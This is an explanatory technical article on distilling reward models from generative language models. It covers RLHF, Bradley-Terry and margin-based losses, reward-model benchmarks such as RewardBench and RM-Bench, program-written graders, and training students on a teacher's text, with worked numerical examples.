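# Distilling reward models from generative language models: how the methods work and how they compare

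## What it means to distil a reward model from a language model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a judgement of how good the answer is. Developers use reward models as a stand-in for human preference because people cannot grade every answer a language model writes during training. Reward models were themselves first trained on human judgements, but many developers now train them on the judgements of another language model, often a much larger one. This is called distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce something a teacher model can already do. Here the student is the reward model, and the teacher is a generative language model, one that writes text, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

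### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models are important because of their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. This version starts with a GPT-3 model already trained on human-written example answers, then follows three steps.

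The first step is to collect preferences. Labellers at OpenAI saw a prompt with four to nine answers and ranked the answers from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each with the prompt, a better ("chosen") answer and a worse ("rejected") answer. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs.

In step two, the researchers train a reward model on the pairs to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one.

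Step three trains the language model itself, called the policy in this role. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. It is meant to limit over-optimisation, where further gains in the reward model's score make the answers worse. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

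Step one is the expensive part. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The resulting reward-model dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Even so, any two labellers agreed only 72.6% of the time, so a single human label is fairly noisy. Developers may also have to pay for more labels later, since they can repeat steps two and three with fresh comparisons of the improved policy's answers.

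Good human annotation costs more on complex tasks because fewer people can do it. For example, far fewer people can tell which of two proofs is correct than which of two emails reads better. In *RM-Distiller*, a study that compares several ways of distilling reward models, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) give this rising cost as the main reason for getting labels from a language model.

### Turning pairs into scores

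The standard training loss for a reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 proposal for analysing paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a score *r*, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss for one preference pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

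Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, so the model assigns an 82% probability to the label it was supposed to predict. The loss is −log(0.82), or about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore change its weights the most.

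This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. The label also doesn't indicate how strong the preference is, so the loss treats a pair in which the chosen answer is slightly better the same as a pair in which the rejected answer is dangerous nonsense. Several methods that try to improve on plain distillation replace or extend the loss for this reason.

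### Scalar and generative reward models

InstructGPT uses a scalar reward model, which many papers also call discriminative. Developers build this kind of model by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The model reads the prompt and answer once to produce that number. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training the largest reward models could be unstable.

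A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and gives its verdict as text. In the usual form, described in *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model receives an instruction, a prompt and two answers, and writes "A" or "B". Its training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct letter. Many recent versions write an analysis of both answers before the letter, which tends to make the verdict more accurate. A large general-purpose model with a suitable instruction can do the same job without special training, which is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Hybrid models, which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) calls semi-scalar, write a critique and also output a number.

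A large judge that is good at telling answers apart could supply the rewards in step three directly, but this would take many calls. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer that the policy samples. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces each one according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. For a group of eight answers, a scalar model does eight quick readings, while a judge that compares answers two at a time needs 28 calls to cover every pair. Wang and colleagues, whose method rewards an answer for each rival it beats, get their best results by taking eight votes on each comparison. For a full set of pairs, that would mean 224 calls per prompt, possibly with a written analysis in each, and training goes through thousands of prompts. Zhou and colleagues name the fees for commercial models and the waiting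 time as the practical limits on using a judge this way.

### The basic pipeline

In distillation, the judge does its work before the reinforcement learning starts. An example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the steps. Two answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat differ by only one word. The first correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum *superposition*, while the second wrongly says *entanglement*.

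1. Collect prompts. Nobody needs to have answered or labelled them. Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 from an existing dataset.
2. Obtain two answers to each prompt. Zhou and colleagues had four small open models from different families write answers and drew two at random, so that style and quality would vary.
3. Ask the teacher which answer is better. For the cat, a competent teacher picks "superposition". The teachers in this study were GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba.
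4. Train the student on the resulting pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters.

The student is trained as in InstructGPT, except that the labels come from a teacher language model instead of people. This pipeline needs 10,000 verdicts once, after which the teacher is no longer needed. If the teacher instead compared all pairs in groups of eight responses during reinforcement learning, 10,000 calls would cover only about 357 prompts. The drawback of distillation is that the loss treats the teacher's verdicts as correct, so if the teacher is biased toward long answers, the labels pass that bias on to the student.

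The idea goes back at least to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). Anthropic had already trained a model with human feedback to be helpful and wanted to make it harmless without collecting human labels for harmlessness. The researchers gave a language model pairs of answers as multiple-choice questions and used its choices as the preference labels. Letting the model reason in writing first improved the choices. Crowdworkers judged the final policy to be as good as or better than one trained with human feedback on harmlessness.

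This approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Wu describes it as the same sequence as RLHF with a language model as the labeller, and reports that a 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues, also called RLAIF, found performance comparable to RLHF. Neither result shows that AI labels are as good as human ones on every task, but they were enough to make the practice accepted, and Zhou and colleagues now call it standard.

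### What else the teacher can hand over

A label that says "the first answer is better" contains at most one bit of information. The teacher may have worked through a page of physics to get there, and the student sees none of it. Most of the methods in this field are attempts to pass on more. For the cat question, a teacher could also supply:

- scores, say 9 out of 10 for the correct answer and 4 for the wrong one. The difference between them, 5, is the score margin, and it tells the student how strongly the teacher prefers one answer.
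- critiques, short written assessments such as "confuses entanglement with superposition". The student can read these alongside the answer or learn to write them itself.
- rewritten answers. The teacher can take the wrong answer and correct the one bad word, which produces a pair that differs only in the thing that matters. It can also damage a good answer on purpose.
- its own text. The student can practise predicting the teacher's answer word by word while it learns to score, the hope being that it keeps its general command of language.

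A method can use any mixture of these. Zhou and colleagues combine scores, rewritten answers and the teacher's own text, but leave critiques out of the student's input. Methods thus differ mostly in what the teacher supplies, and two papers with unrelated names can describe nearly the same method.

### A second meaning of the phrase

"Reward model distillation" can also mean distilling from a reward model. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024), the reward model is the teacher and the policy is the student.

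Fisch and colleagues start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats the policy as having an implicit reward for each answer, proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is to write that answer than the original model was. Fisch and colleagues show that DPO can drive these implicit rewards towards infinity on finite data, sometimes to the point where the policy almost never writes the answers that people preferred. To address this, they first train an explicit reward model. They then train the policy to make the difference between its implicit rewards for two answers match the difference between the reward model's scores, with a squared penalty for any mismatch.

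The squared penalty is easy to confuse with the one Zhou and colleagues use to match a reward model's score differences to a teacher's. The two have almost the same form but are used to train different models. The discussion below covers only distilling a language model *into* a reward model.

### How the benchmarks measure accuracy

Researchers mostly compare reward models by their accuracy on three public test sets. The oldest is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Each item has a prompt, a verified better answer and a verified worse one. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if it scores the better one higher. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The items fall into four main sections: Chat (ordinary conversation), Chat Hard (trick questions and subtly different instructions), Safety (refusing dangerous requests without refusing harmless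 ones) and Reasoning (mathematics and code). The original overall score also includes older preference datasets at half weight. Zhou and colleagues average only the four main sections, so their averages are not directly comparable with the overall scores on the early leaderboard.

Liu and colleagues objected that in tests of this kind a stronger model often wrote the better answer and a weaker model the worse one, so a reward model could score well by recognising the polish of the stronger writing. For RM-Bench, they had GPT-4o write nearly all the answers, good and bad, and put small errors into the bad ones. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullets. Pairing each style of good answer with each style of bad answer gives nine combinations, which fall into easy, normal and hard cases.

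| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Chosen: detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Chosen: detailed, Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

In an easy case, the correct answer is also the more elaborate one. In a hard case, the wrong answer is more elaborate, and in a normal case the two answers match in style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a later paper on removing biases from reward models, explains that a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on easy cases and badly on hard ones. A model that always picked the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy cases, 0% on hard cases and about 50% on normal ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so its bias shows up only in the separate scores.

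Real reward models often showed this. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best on average in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy cases, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. The cat question shows how this happens in another model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, which gave the correct answer 4.48 and the answer with a one-word error 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, above the correct answer's.

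*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the newest of the three benchmarks, and its team overlaps with RewardBench's. It tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. One domain, Ties, instead has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

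Models score about 20 points lower here than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop is probably arithmetic, because a model that wins 90% of two-way comparisons would win three in a row only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The two sets of percentages are therefore not directly comparable. Somewhat surprisingly, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, came first with 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5%, although it was well ahead in mathematics.

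All three benchmarks measure whether a reward model orders fixed answers correctly. The evidence that this predicts a better policy is weaker than the benchmark papers' abstracts suggest. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policy performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Both figures are based on only four reward models, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation for best-of-N sampling, where a system draws N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. For reinforcement learning, they warn that the policy can turn out much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different base models, so it is not safe to simply pick the top scorer from a leaderboard.

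## Training the student on the teacher's labels, scores and text

The basic pipeline discards some of the teacher's output. Zhou and colleagues give the teacher a question and two answers, and ask it to assign each answer an overall score from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only that order, so scores of 8 and 5 give the student the same training signal as 8 and 7. The teacher produces the scores in the same call as the label, so using them requires no extra calls.

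### Losses that use the teacher's scores

Let *d* be the student's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and let *m* be the teacher's score margin. With teacher scores of 8 and 5, *m* is 3. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is −log sigmoid(*d*), which is 0.31 when *d* is 1 and 0.007 when *d* is 5. The loss keeps falling as *d* grows, so training always pushes the two scores further apart, though the gradient shrinks.

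Meta introduced a version with a margin for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023:

loss = −log sigmoid(d − m)

Llama 2 took the margin from human annotators, who marked how strongly they preferred an answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues use the teacher's score margin. Subtracting a margin of m = 3 shifts the loss curve to the right by 3, so the student needs a difference of 4 to get the loss it would otherwise get at 1. The loss is 2.13 at d = 1, even though the student has ranked the pair correctly, and 0.13 at d = 5. Zhou and colleagues describe the margin as a lower bound on the difference, but it is a loose one, because the loss is still 0.69 at d = 3 and keeps falling after that. The margin makes the loss push harder on pairs that the teacher scores far apart, but it doesn't give the student a difference to stop at.

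Soft labels do. LSAM, a method from 2024, replaces the certain label "the first answer is better" with a probability *p*, which Zhou and colleagues compute as sigmoid(m). For a margin of 3, p is about 0.95. The loss is

loss = −p log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − sigmoid(d))

which is 0.36 at d = 1 and 0.24 at d = 5. The formula is easier to understand after a small rearrangement. Since log(1 − sigmoid(d)) equals log sigmoid(d) − d, the loss is the same as

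loss = −log sigmoid(d) + (1 − p) d

This is the plain loss plus a penalty of about 0.05 for every point of the difference d. Until d reaches 3, increasing it lowers the plain loss by more than it raises the penalty. Beyond 3 the penalty grows faster than the plain loss falls, so the total loss is lowest exactly at the teacher's margin.

*GRAM* (2025), a generative reward model, uses a related idea, label smoothing, and also derives it as a Bradley-Terry loss with an added regularisation term. Smoothing raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on one evaluation and from 82.1% to 83.6% on another. GRAM smooths every label by the same fixed amount, so the gains come from making labels less certain in general and aren't evidence that a teacher's scores help.

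The other two losses are regressions, which train the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers. SteerLM, from 2023, does this for each answer separately:

loss = (r_chosen − 8)² + (r_rejected − 5)²

The original method predicted several qualities of an answer, such as its correctness and verbosity. Zhou and colleagues reduce these to one overall score. Unlike the losses above, this loss depends on the student's scores themselves as well as on the difference between them. Student scores of 7 and 6 give a loss of 2, scores of 6 and 5 give a loss of 4, and scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of 52, although d is 1 in all three cases.

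RM-Distiller's own loss, which Zhou and colleagues call margin-aware regression, compares only the differences:

loss = (d − m)²

It is 4 when d is 1 and also 4 when d is 5, because both are two points away from the teacher's margin.

The two regressions are closely related. If the student's error is *a* on the chosen answer and *b* on the rejected one, then

a² + b² = ½(a − b)² + ½(a + b)²

The left side is the SteerLM loss. The first term on the right is half the margin regression loss, and the second measures how far the student scores both answers too high or too low. For the student that gives 2 and 1, the errors are −6 and −4, so the two terms are 2 and 50, and nearly all of its loss comes from scoring both answers too low. Margin regression drops the second term. This seems sensible for reinforcement learning that only compares answers to the same prompt, because shifting all their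 scores by the same amount doesn't change the comparison. However, a single score then no longer means anything by itself.

| Loss | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.007 | none, keeps falling |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 | none, keeps falling |
| Soft label (LSAM) | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.24 | d = 3 |
| Margin regression (RM-Distiller) | 4 | 0 | 4 | d = 3 |

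The sizes of the numbers in different rows can't be compared, because each loss has its own units. Training depends on the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a pair moves the student's weights.

The soft-label and margin-regression losses are both lowest when the student's difference d equals the teacher's difference m, which is 3 here. The slope of the soft-label loss is sigmoid(d) − sigmoid(m), which is −0.22 at d = 1 and +0.04 at d = 5, so it corrects an underconfident student about five times as strongly as one that is overconfident by the same amount. The slope of margin regression is 2(d − m), which is −4 and +4 at the same points, so it corrects both equally. Its larger slopes probably matter little in themselves, because AdamW, the optimiser that Zhou and colleagues use, rescales its updates by the recent size of the slopes.

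The more important difference is how the losses weight pairs. The slope of the soft-label loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude, while the slope of margin regression grows with the error. At the start of training, when d = 0 for every pair, margin regression gives a pair the teacher scored 10 and 1 nine times the weight of a pair it scored 8 and 7. Soft labels give it only about twice the weight. Margin regression's heavier weighting of large gaps is useful if those are the teacher's most reliable ones. But if the teacher sometimes gives a 10 to a long, confident and wrong answer, margin regression can give that mistake nine times the weight of a one-point gap.

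Scoring on a scale from 1 to 10 makes soft labels less informative, because the sigmoid that converts the gap between two scores into a target probability quickly approaches 1. A gap of 1 gives a target of 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98, so gaps of 5 and 9 give the student almost the same target. Dividing the gap by 3 first would spread the targets out, to 0.58 for a gap of 1, 0.79 for a gap of 4 and 0.95 for a gap of 9. The formula in RM-Distiller's appendix has no such divisor, so its results for LSAM may understate what soft labels can do.

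Margin Bradley-Terry has a similar problem. With a margin of 9, a student that already separates the answers by 5 points still has a loss of 4.02, the same as the plain loss for a student that ranks the pair wrong by 4 points. Comparing these losses on raw scores therefore partly measures how well each one handles the scale of the scores. Margin regression handles it best, because the student can learn to output larger numbers. In the step-by-step test of RM-Distiller, replacing the plain loss with margin regression added 2.4 points on RewardBench with GPT-4o as teacher and 3.9 with Qwen3-14B.

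### Comparing the losses on matched human data

Bradley-Terry training and regression are hard to compare fairly because they normally use different data. Bradley-Terry needs comparisons between answers, and regression needs a rating for each answer. Researchers often convert ratings into comparisons by subtracting them, but people who rate answers one at a time may give two answers a 3 and still prefer one of them.

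In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and answers. Annotators first rated two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

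Three to five people normally judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and removed pairs on which people disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average, which left 6,766 pairs for training. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. But annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the comparisons contained information that the ratings had missed.

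Besides the plain and margin losses, Wang and colleagues tested a new one, scaled Bradley-Terry:

loss = −m log sigmoid(d)

Multiplying by m has the same effect as showing the student a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
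| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch are only 0.3 points apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between them matters little, as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations, including how strong each preference is.

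Surprisingly, the margin loss did no better than the plain loss, even though it uses that strength. Their explanation matches the worked example above. When the annotators mark an answer as much better and the model puts it ahead by 1, the margin loss is 2.13. The loss is the same when the model ranks a "slightly better" pair wrongly by 1, so the margin loss can penalize a correct ranking as much as an incorrect one. The scaled loss is 0.94 in the first case and 1.31 in the second.

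Wang and colleagues did not test margin regression, but there is reason to expect it to share the advantage of scaled Bradley-Terry. At the start of training, when the student's score differences are near zero, the slope of both losses is proportional to m, so both give a "much better" pair three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. Under margin Bradley-Terry the ratio is only about 1.3. Later in training, scaled Bradley-Terry keeps widening the score difference, while margin regression stops at the target.

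Wang and colleagues also suggest that emphasising strong preferences makes training more robust, since people make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better. This is less clear for a language model's scores, because a teacher biased towards length could give the largest score gaps to the pairs where that bias is strongest.

The combined method trains the model first on helpfulness ratings and then on the preferences with the scaled loss. It scored 93.7 on RewardBench, compared with 92.2 when the two stages were reversed. A technique called ExPO, which extends the second stage's change in the model's weights further in the same direction, then raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1. This was the highest score of more than 140 models on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

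In one control experiment, they replaced the separately collected preferences in stage two with comparisons computed from the ratings. The score was 92.9, no better than that of the regression model they had started with. The second stage had helped because the separate preferences added new judgements. A teacher that produces the scores and the label in the same call adds no new judgement, so training on its scores first and its labels second would probably gain little. Asking the teacher to compare the answers in a separate call might do better, but it would double the number of calls.

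These differences are small, and the way Wang and colleagues selected their models makes them harder to interpret. For each loss, they tried three learning rates, evaluated several saved versions of the model and reported the highest RewardBench score. With 2,985 test items, chance alone can move a score near 92% by about half a point. The 1.2-point difference between the plain and scaled losses is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but the 0.3-point difference between scaled Bradley-Terry and regression is not.

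Cleaning the labels made about as much difference as the choice of loss. Keeping the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely lowered the combined model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and averaging every annotation instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3. This suggests that having the teacher label each pair several times and dropping pairs with conflicting labels could help distillation as much as a better loss, although the study used human labels and a much larger student than most distillation work.

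Other work on margins is more favourable. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) describes adaptive margins as "widely regarded as an effective method" for helping Bradley-Terry models generalise, and sets them using the part of the reward model that generates text. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets them from the reward model's confidence and reports better accuracy and downstream results. It also warns that a margin can penalise small differences in quality too heavily.

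*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) helps to explain the disagreement. On pairs with a strong preference, a margin alone brought only minor improvements, which the researchers attribute to the already large differences within these pairs. Soft labels helped there because they kept the training loss from falling too quickly, and combining them with a margin worked particularly well. Adding a margin to the whole dataset also helped. So a margin can be useful, but its benefit depends on the data and on the size of the margins. The matched comparison by Wang and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that a margin will help.

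The choice of loss also affects how a developer can use the scores. The regression model's outputs stay close to the 0 to 4 scale of the ratings, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The combined model with ExPO gave RewardBench answers scores between −33.5 and 2.7, and an answer with a score of −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one. Its scores are useful only for comparing answers to the same prompt, which is enough for reinforcement learning but not for filtering a dataset by a fixed threshold.

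### Replacing the teacher's calls with programs

All of these losses require the teacher to read every pair. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, avoid this by having a language model write a grading procedure once, as code. Their system, PAJAMA, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 80 short Python functions, each of which takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score. To vary the functions, the researchers guided the writing with ten rubrics, such as relevance, readability, logical coherence and density of evidence. A function for relevance might count how many words an answer shares with the question.

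The functions then label a preference pair in four steps.

1. Each function scores both answers. The system rescales the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and subtracts one from the other.
2. If the difference is large enough, the function votes for the answer with the higher score. Otherwise it abstains.
3. Only the functions that did best on a small set of labelled pairs get a vote. For the two datasets in the reward-model experiment, this left 8 and 21 of the original 80.
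4. A statistical model combines the votes into one label. It estimates how reliable each function is from the pattern of agreement and disagreement between them.

The two datasets, Prometheus and JudgeLM, already had labels from GPT-4. Huang and colleagues took 20,000 pairs from each, relabelled them with the programs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Zhou and colleagues also use.

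| Dataset | Labels from | Labelling cost | Accuracy on the same dataset | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2 | 52.2 |
| Prometheus | Programs | $7.21 | 92.2 | 55.8 |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2 | 57.5 |
| JudgeLM | Programs | $6.49 | 82.8 | 61.6 |

The programs were about 50 times cheaper, and their cost would stay the same even for a million pairs. Students trained on the programs' labels also scored 3.6 and 4.1 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's labels. They did worse on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but GPT-4 had labelled those pairs too, which favours the students trained on its labels.

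The RewardBench result is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing scores 50%. Zhou and colleagues reached 70.3% with the same student, the same plain loss and only 10,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The two studies used different prompts, answers and learning rates, so the reason for the gap is unclear, but the GPT-4 students in Huang and colleagues' experiment are weak baselines. All four students scored below 50% on Chat Hard, the section with trick questions. The students trained on JudgeLM with program labels scored 97.5% on one mathematics subset, against 83.0% with GPT-4 labels, but only 44% to 55% on the six programming languages. The experiment shows that cheap programs can beat GPT-4 labels when neither works well, but not that they can replace a good teacher.

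A program that measures sentence length, vocabulary or word overlap can't be used to determine whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates "superposition" or "entanglement". Even the rubric for factual accuracy relies on outward signs, such as names, dates, citations and cautious wording. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that programs may not generalise to complex reasoning, and suggest training a reward model on their labels as one remedy. The results give this some support, as the students agreed with the GPT-4 test labels more often than the programs did, by 3.4 points on Prometheus and 1.7 on JudgeLM. However, a student can average out random mistakes in its labels but not mistakes that the programs make every time.

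One clear advantage of the programs is that people can read and edit them. Each program scores one answer without seeing the other, so the order of the answers can't affect the result, whereas swapping the order changed the language-model judges' verdicts in 40% to 94% of cases. But adding headings, bullet points and emojis to one of two equally good answers changed the programs' verdicts 23.1% of the time. After a coding agent edited the programs to remove bonuses for such formatting, this fell to 13.7%, although the formatted answer then won slightly more often overall (53.3%, up from 48.9%).

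### Training on the teacher's text

The student starts out as a language model that can write. Training it only to grade, with labels and scores, changes the layers it uses for both tasks. It may then gradually lose general knowledge of language that it needs to judge unfamiliar answers, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Zhou and colleagues cite *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) for the argument that training only on preferences damages a reward model's ability to generalise. Zhou and colleagues use the teacher's own answers to prevent this. Yang, Ding and colleagues had earlier proposed regularising the model's hidden states, which are the internal lists of numbers it computes from a text before its final layer turns them into an output. They add a term to the loss that discourages the hidden states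 from losing what the model already knows.

In RM-Distiller, the student keeps its original layer for predicting words and gains a second output layer that produces the score. The teacher writes its own answer to each prompt, and the student practises predicting that answer while it learns to score the preference pairs. The total loss is

loss = (1 − α − β) × margin regression + α × log-likelihood term + β × KL term

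where α and β are weights that the researchers choose.

The log-likelihood term goes through the teacher's answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each position it takes −log of the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, and then averages over the answer. The KL term, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the student's probabilities for every possible next token with the teacher's:

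KL = sum over all tokens of P_teacher × log(P_teacher / P_student)

Suppose the teacher, writing about the cat, has reached "This illustrates quantum". It gives "superposition" a probability of 0.7, "uncertainty" 0.2 and all other tokens together 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the teacher then writes "superposition", the log-likelihood term is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. If we treat all the other tokens as one, the KL term is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.24.

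The log-likelihood term is lowest when the student is certain of "superposition", whereas the KL term is lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The KL term therefore also teaches the student, from a single answer, that "uncertainty" would have been a reasonable choice. The log-likelihood term would teach roughly the same thing given enough sampled answers, since the teacher would write "uncertainty" in about a fifth of them.

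The KL term requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which Zhou and colleagues could not obtain from GPT-4o because it is closed. It also requires the teacher and the student to divide text into the same tokens. If "superposition" is one token for the teacher but two for the student, "super" and "position", their probabilities are for different tokens and the KL sum is meaningless. Zhou and colleagues therefore set β to zero when either requirement is not met, and use the KL term only with Qwen3-14B, which comes from the same family as the student. The log-likelihood term works with any teacher, because the student can split the finished text into its own tokens.

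Neither term makes the finished reward model slower, since scoring an answer doesn't require the word-predicting layer. The extra work is in training and in having the teacher write a full answer to every prompt. RM-Distiller needs those answers anyway, because the teacher uses them as a reference when rewriting rejected answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested several values of the log-likelihood weight α with GPT-4o. They then kept α at 0.2, the best value from that test, and tested several values of the KL weight β with Qwen3-14B.

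| | Weight 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, varying α** | | | | |
| RewardBench | 76.8 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 76.0 |
| RM-Bench, average | 58.8 | 60.5 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 79.8 | 80.6 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 34.6 | 37.7 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| **Qwen3-14B, varying β** | | | | |
| RewardBench | 78.9 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 79.0 |
| RM-Bench, average | 60.4 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 61.6 |
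| RM-Bench, easy | 89.1 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 27.5 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 31.5 |

With GPT-4o as the teacher, training on the teacher's text added up to 2.7 points on RewardBench, but raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 pushed the score below that of a student trained without the text. With Qwen3-14B, the log-likelihood term had almost no effect. A student trained without the teacher's text scored 78.7 on RewardBench and 61.5 on RM-Bench, compared with 78.9 and 60.4 for one trained with the log-likelihood term alone (α = 0.2, β = 0). Adding the KL term at a weight of 0.2 raised the scores to 80.2 and 62.7.

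The RewardBench score falls at a KL weight of 0.1, rises at 0.2 and falls again at 0.3. These changes could easily be variation between training runs, and Zhou and colleagues report only one result per setting. They also chose the weights using the same benchmarks they use for their final results, which tends to make the best setting look slightly better than it is. The KL term's 1.3-point gain on RewardBench could therefore be mostly luck.

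The best weights may not carry over to other setups either. The terms have different units, so a term with a weight of 0.2 doesn't necessarily have 20% of the influence. In the examples above, a two-point gap between the student's margin and the teacher's adds 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to the total loss, while the two text terms together add about 0.19. Scoring answers from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 10 would roughly halve the margins and cut the regression loss to about a quarter, so the same weights would give the text much more influence.

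Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on the teacher's text keeps the student from relying on superficial patterns. Their RM-Bench results support this for the KL term but not for the log-likelihood term. A large gap between a student's accuracy on easy and hard cases indicates a bias towards elaborate answers. With Qwen3-14B, the gap shrinks from 62 points to 53 as the weight on the KL term, β, rises from 0 to 0.2. With GPT-4o, it grows from 45 points to 54 as the weight on the log-likelihood term, α, rises from 0 to 0.2, and it reaches 59 at 0.3. Most of the improvement in the average comes from the easy cases. Practising GPT-4o's writing style may make the student favour answers in that style, but Zhou and colleagues don't test this. A developer mainly worried about length and formatting would have done better with an α of 0.1, which gives the highest accuracy on hard cases, 37.7%,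 but scores 1.3 points lower on RewardBench.

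## Giving the reward model the teacher's critiques to read

A student trained on the teacher's labels, scores or text has to judge answers without the teacher's help after training. To mark down an answer that says Schrödinger's cat illustrates entanglement, it has to know enough physics to notice the mistake. In SynRM, the teacher writes a short critique of each answer, and the student reads the critique along with the answer before giving a score. If the teacher writes that the answer confuses entanglement with superposition, the student doesn't need to know the physics, only that a factual error matters more than a dull style.

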